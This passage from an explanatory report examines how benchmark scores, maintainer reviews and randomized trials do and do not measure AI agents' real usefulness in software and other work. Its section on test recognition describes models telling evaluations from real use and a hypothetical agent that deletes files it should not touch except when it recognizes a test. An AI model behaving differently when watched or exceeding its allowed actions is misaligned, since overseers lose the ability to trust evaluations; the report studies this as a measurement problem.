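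The choice of tasks can also bias a score. Benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models fail today but might manage within a year or two, which could favor or disfavor models compared with a random sample of work. Developers can also train a model on any task that software can grade, by repeatedly adjusting the model towards the attempts that pass. They do a lot of this training, so Kwa thinks it is hard to build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at least slightly.

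Results on real paid work can be hard to predict, as SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, shows. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found that price did not correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law in which systems with good test results disappointed in use. In one case, a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had done well in internal validation. It then missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The collection shows that such gaps occur in several fields, but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for them. Some of the systems, including the sepsis program, are also older prediction tools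 rather than generative AI.

### Two attempts at open-ended research

Research is an extreme case of work without an answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave similar results.

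Two cases are enough to show that an agent can finish the engineering and still produce research that experts reject, but too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. With no successes in two attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 66%, and an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both attempts one time in four. The original authors also had their own answers to the questions, so they were well informed but perhaps less open to a different approach. Still, the result agrees with METR's recent finding that its staff had no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for it.

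### Passing the tests and passing review

The premise about grading is easier to test, because people can review work that a grader has already passed. METR did this in March 2026 with SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

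METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a reason. The main analysis included only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted all the others as rejected.

Reviewers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human repairs to review, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

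After this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

| | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Passed the benchmark's tests | about 58% |
| Passed the tests and the maintainers' review | about 23% |
| The same, adjusted for the human baseline | about 33% |

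According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes, even after the adjustment. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code or did not fix the reported problem. The main improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that more changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. This matters to the firm because an engineer can tidy clumsy code in minutes, but a repair that doesn't work has to be redone.

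The human baseline is uncertain. With 47 repairs, the 95% Wilson interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at the lower limit and 29 at the upper, so it remains substantial either way. Dividing by 0.68 correctly adjusts for maintainers' imperfect grading only if they never accept a bad change. If they sometimes do, the agents' true rate is lower than the adjusted rate.

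METR also assumed that every change that failed the tests was unacceptable, which probably makes the gap look too wide. Maintainers reviewed 31 such changes across 27 tasks and found only one task on which the tests had rejected valid work. But METR did not choose this sample at random, and OpenAI's later work on the same benchmark suggests that faulty tests are more common than the sample indicates.

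The conditions also differed from real review. The maintainers had no automated checks to run and ignored missing tests, which favored the agents. But the agents got only one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the agents lack the ability to pass review. The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model is about a year old.

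METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than the test scores, but this evidence is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR used only models that were state of the art at release.

A merge is weaker evidence of a change's quality than these maintainers' verdicts. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI are closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. A high merge rate may therefore only reflect a lack of careful review.

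### When a model recognizes a test

An evaluator can match the scaffolds, tools and token budgets of daily use, but will find it harder to keep the model from recognizing a test. A tidy task, an invented company or an empty computer can each reveal that the situation isn't real. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

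The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Newer models may do better. Because the models were asked to identify tests, the results do not show that they notice tests unprompted or change their behavior.

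If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the effect on safety results can be large. Suppose an agent deletes files it shouldn't touch in 1% of ordinary runs but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. The evaluator will see a deletion in about 0.1% of test runs. Running 100,000 tests would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the rate in ordinary use.

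Building evaluations from real usage reduces this problem and makes the tasks more representative. An evaluator can take recorded requests from users who consented, remove personal details, and let a new model continue from the point where the old one replied. The firm could do the same with its engineers' requests. This works better for conversations than for agents, because the files and websites the agents used may have changed, and the new model may again recognize the test if they are replaced with simulations. Users also chose their requests with the old model's abilities in mind, so the sample leaves out tasks they thought it couldn't do.

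Records of use don't show how much an AI system helped. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* describes a study in which Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, interviewed 53 and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. The engineers reported a 50% gain in productivity. The transcripts can show what the engineers asked for, but the 50% is their own estimate, and people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them.

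### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

The clearest example comes from METR's randomized trial of early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

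S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The estimate was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. Tasks took longer when developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers had predicted a saving of 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

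Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, knew their projects extremely well, and worked on large and complex code. The AI was unreliable, so the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The sample was too small to separate these causes confidently.

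At the time, the best models could solve roughly 40% to 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but that score did not imply that they would save an expert any time on familiar code. The trial's measurement of AI tools is now out of date, since nobody would choose those models today. Its finding about self-reports is more likely to still hold, because it concerns people's judgment of their own speed.

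### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
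| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that AI went from slowing developers down to modestly speeding them up, but METR considers them unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

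If developers withhold the tasks AI helps with most, a study will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose 100 tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, for an average of 25%. If developers withhold 20 of those 30 tasks, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 16%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit.

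Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### What happened at a company that wanted to double its output

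Company records avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a public goal for engineers to merge twice as many pull requests within twelve months.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but other things at the company changed over the same period. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after first using AI with the output of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The result depends on how the comparison handles changes that affected everyone:

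| Estimate | Pull requests, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Raw increase by April 2026 | 2.09 times |
| Effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use, simpler model | 1.72 times |
| The same, allowing for changes in each calendar month (main estimate) | 1.46 times |
| Average effect since adoption, allowing for each month | 1.22 times |
| Average effect, two methods that use only developers who have not yet adopted AI as controls | 1.14 and 1.18 times |

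Neither estimate in the last row is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues plausibly argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI. But the main estimate also has a weakness, because most of it comes from the link between output and accumulated AI use, and productive developers may simply use AI more. The evidence supports a real increase in pull requests, though probably well short of the doubling in the raw figures.

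More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful work, especially when management has made them a target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so developers were not just raising the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, as He and colleagues acknowledge, these findings don't show how valuable the added code was.

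The number of pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that works now but is hard to maintain.

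Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits Becker and colleagues' suspicion that AI can add less to large, mature projects. The company let developers use AI without limit and encouraged them to experiment, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound, not an industry average.

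### Novices in a laboratory

The important users for safety may be beginners, because a model that doesn't help an expert could still help a beginner do something dangerous. In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, and the other could use only the internet.

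In the group with models, 5.2% of people completed the central series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. These percentages correspond to about four and five people, so the difference is weak evidence. Pooling results across the separate tasks, the trial estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% credible interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in success to more than a doubling. The trial doesn't support the idea that good answers on written biology tests translate directly into laboratory success, but it doesn't show that the models were useless, and it can't show what effect the models of late 2026 would have.

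### When benchmarks understate usefulness

Benchmarks can also understate how useful an agent is. Most test the agent working alone and record a failure if any part of the task is missing. People who use agents can divide the work, give the agent only the parts that suit it, and correct its mistakes.

METR's maintainers estimated how close each change was to being acceptable. The unadjusted results imply that the agents got more than 80% of the way to an acceptable change on about 34% of tasks, but the maintainers accepted their work on only 23%. Becker and colleagues had early evidence of the same pattern. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules.

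Partial work can be worth a lot. Suppose half of A's 38 failed repairs are nearly right, and an engineer can finish each in 30 minutes instead of redoing it in two hours. The firm saves another 28.5 hours per 100 bugs, although A's score is still 62%. The saving disappears if engineers take too long to find out which repairs are nearly right. Kwa adds that doubling a model's time horizon does not double the share of work it automates. A better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to resolve.

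Users can also choose what to delegate. If A does better on bugs with clear reports, engineers who give it only those will get more from it than its average score suggests. They have to know which reports are clear, but that is easier than predicting whether A will succeed. Some work doesn't allow this kind of selection. Kwa notes that tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult may need a success rate of at least 98% before automation is worthwhile.

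Even a timed trial can mislead when people work on several tasks at once. Suppose a task takes an engineer two hours alone and two and a half hours with an agent, but she can supervise two agents at once. Timing each task from start to finish shows a 25% slowdown. Yet she completes two tasks in two and a half hours instead of four, so her output per hour is 60% higher.

People also change how they work as they gain experience. In He and colleagues' data, developers' output was about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months of using AI and twice its pre-AI level after nine months, though newer models arrived in the same period. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. A short trial would miss any gains that take months to appear.

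Mondal and Bhardwaj define a system's utility as the change in what a person can do because of it, and describe two ways to measure it. Comparing people with and without AI at the same time shows how much it assists them. Testing them without AI before and after months of use shows whether they have learned something or lost a skill. An assistant could do well on the first measure while eroding people's skills, so a firm that cares about its junior engineers would want both.

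### How far to trust the trials

A randomized trial tests the premise about people directly, but its result needs the same scrutiny as a benchmark score. The confidence interval in Becker and colleagues' trial implies a p-value of about 0.03. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which the slowdown found in the trial would not meet. The interval also implies that the trial could reliably detect only slowdowns of at least 25% or time savings of at least 20%. With similar tasks and developers, the firm would need about 1,100 tasks to detect a 10% time saving.

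Study participants are often unusual. Becker and colleagues chose people who knew their code better than almost anyone, which left less for AI to add. Their result is much more informative about maintainers of large projects than about new employees or people starting a project from scratch. METR's follow-up also had an unusual sample, because the keenest users of AI were the least willing to take part.

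Trials of AI also have some special problems. People in the group without AI may use it secretly, teammates with AI may pass on what they learned from it, and the developer may update the model partway through. The guidelines advise researchers to fix the model version and monitor whether participants follow the rules. Becker and colleagues monitored participants with screen recordings and found forbidden AI use in only three of the 54 recordings they checked.

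A trial takes months to run and more to analyze, and by then developers have released better models. An effect size measured in 2025 may therefore overstate or understate the effect of a current model. Findings about what causes an effect should last longer. For example, if writing code faster overloads reviewers, a better model may ease the problem or make it worse, but a firm still has reason to track its reviewers' hours.

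O'Reilly concludes from METR's difficulties that controlled measurement has become nearly impossible. METR itself is less pessimistic and lists several other designs, each with a cost:

| Design | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or drop out | Less time to learn new ways of working |
| The same fixed tasks for everyone | Developers can't withhold tasks | Less like their own work |
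| Assigning each person to use AI always or never | Less selection of tasks | More people refuse, and the estimate is less precise |
| Records of ordinary use | Many users over a long period | No random assignment |

Because these designs have different weaknesses, agreement between them would be more convincing than a larger trial of any one kind. The firm could also run its own small trial. It chooses the bugs, so it can assign them at random before any engineer sees them, and it can measure total hours, including review, instead of asking engineers how much time they saved.

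### Stating what a result covers

Under the trial guidelines, researchers should name the population, tasks, organization and AI system to which their findings apply, and say what further evidence would justify applying them more widely. Published benchmark results rarely include this much information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public records of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

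For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had no other score to compare. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some missing details may exist in documents outside these records, but readers who rely on public databases won't see them.

Reuel and colleagues propose a shared format that links each score to the exact part of the benchmark, the scoring rule, the settings and the organization that ran the test. It allows incomplete entries, on the grounds that evaluators have rarely kept up long checklists. The format makes omissions visible, but it can't show whether a benchmark resembles a particular buyer's work. The evaluator has to address that in words. For agent A, a statement of scope could look like this:

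| What to state | The firm's statement |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 bugs from its own software that engineers had already repaired |
| System | Agent A, with the versions of its model and scaffold, one million tokens per bug and no internet access |
| Success | The repair passed hidden tests in a single run, and no engineer reviewed it |
| Result | 62%, with a 95% interval of 52% to 72% for similar bugs |
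| People | None worked with the agent, so the result does not measure time saved |
| Not covered | New features, other firms' code and later versions of the agent |
| Evidence needed to go further | Engineers' verdicts on a random sample of passing repairs, and a trial on new bugs that counts all hours worked |
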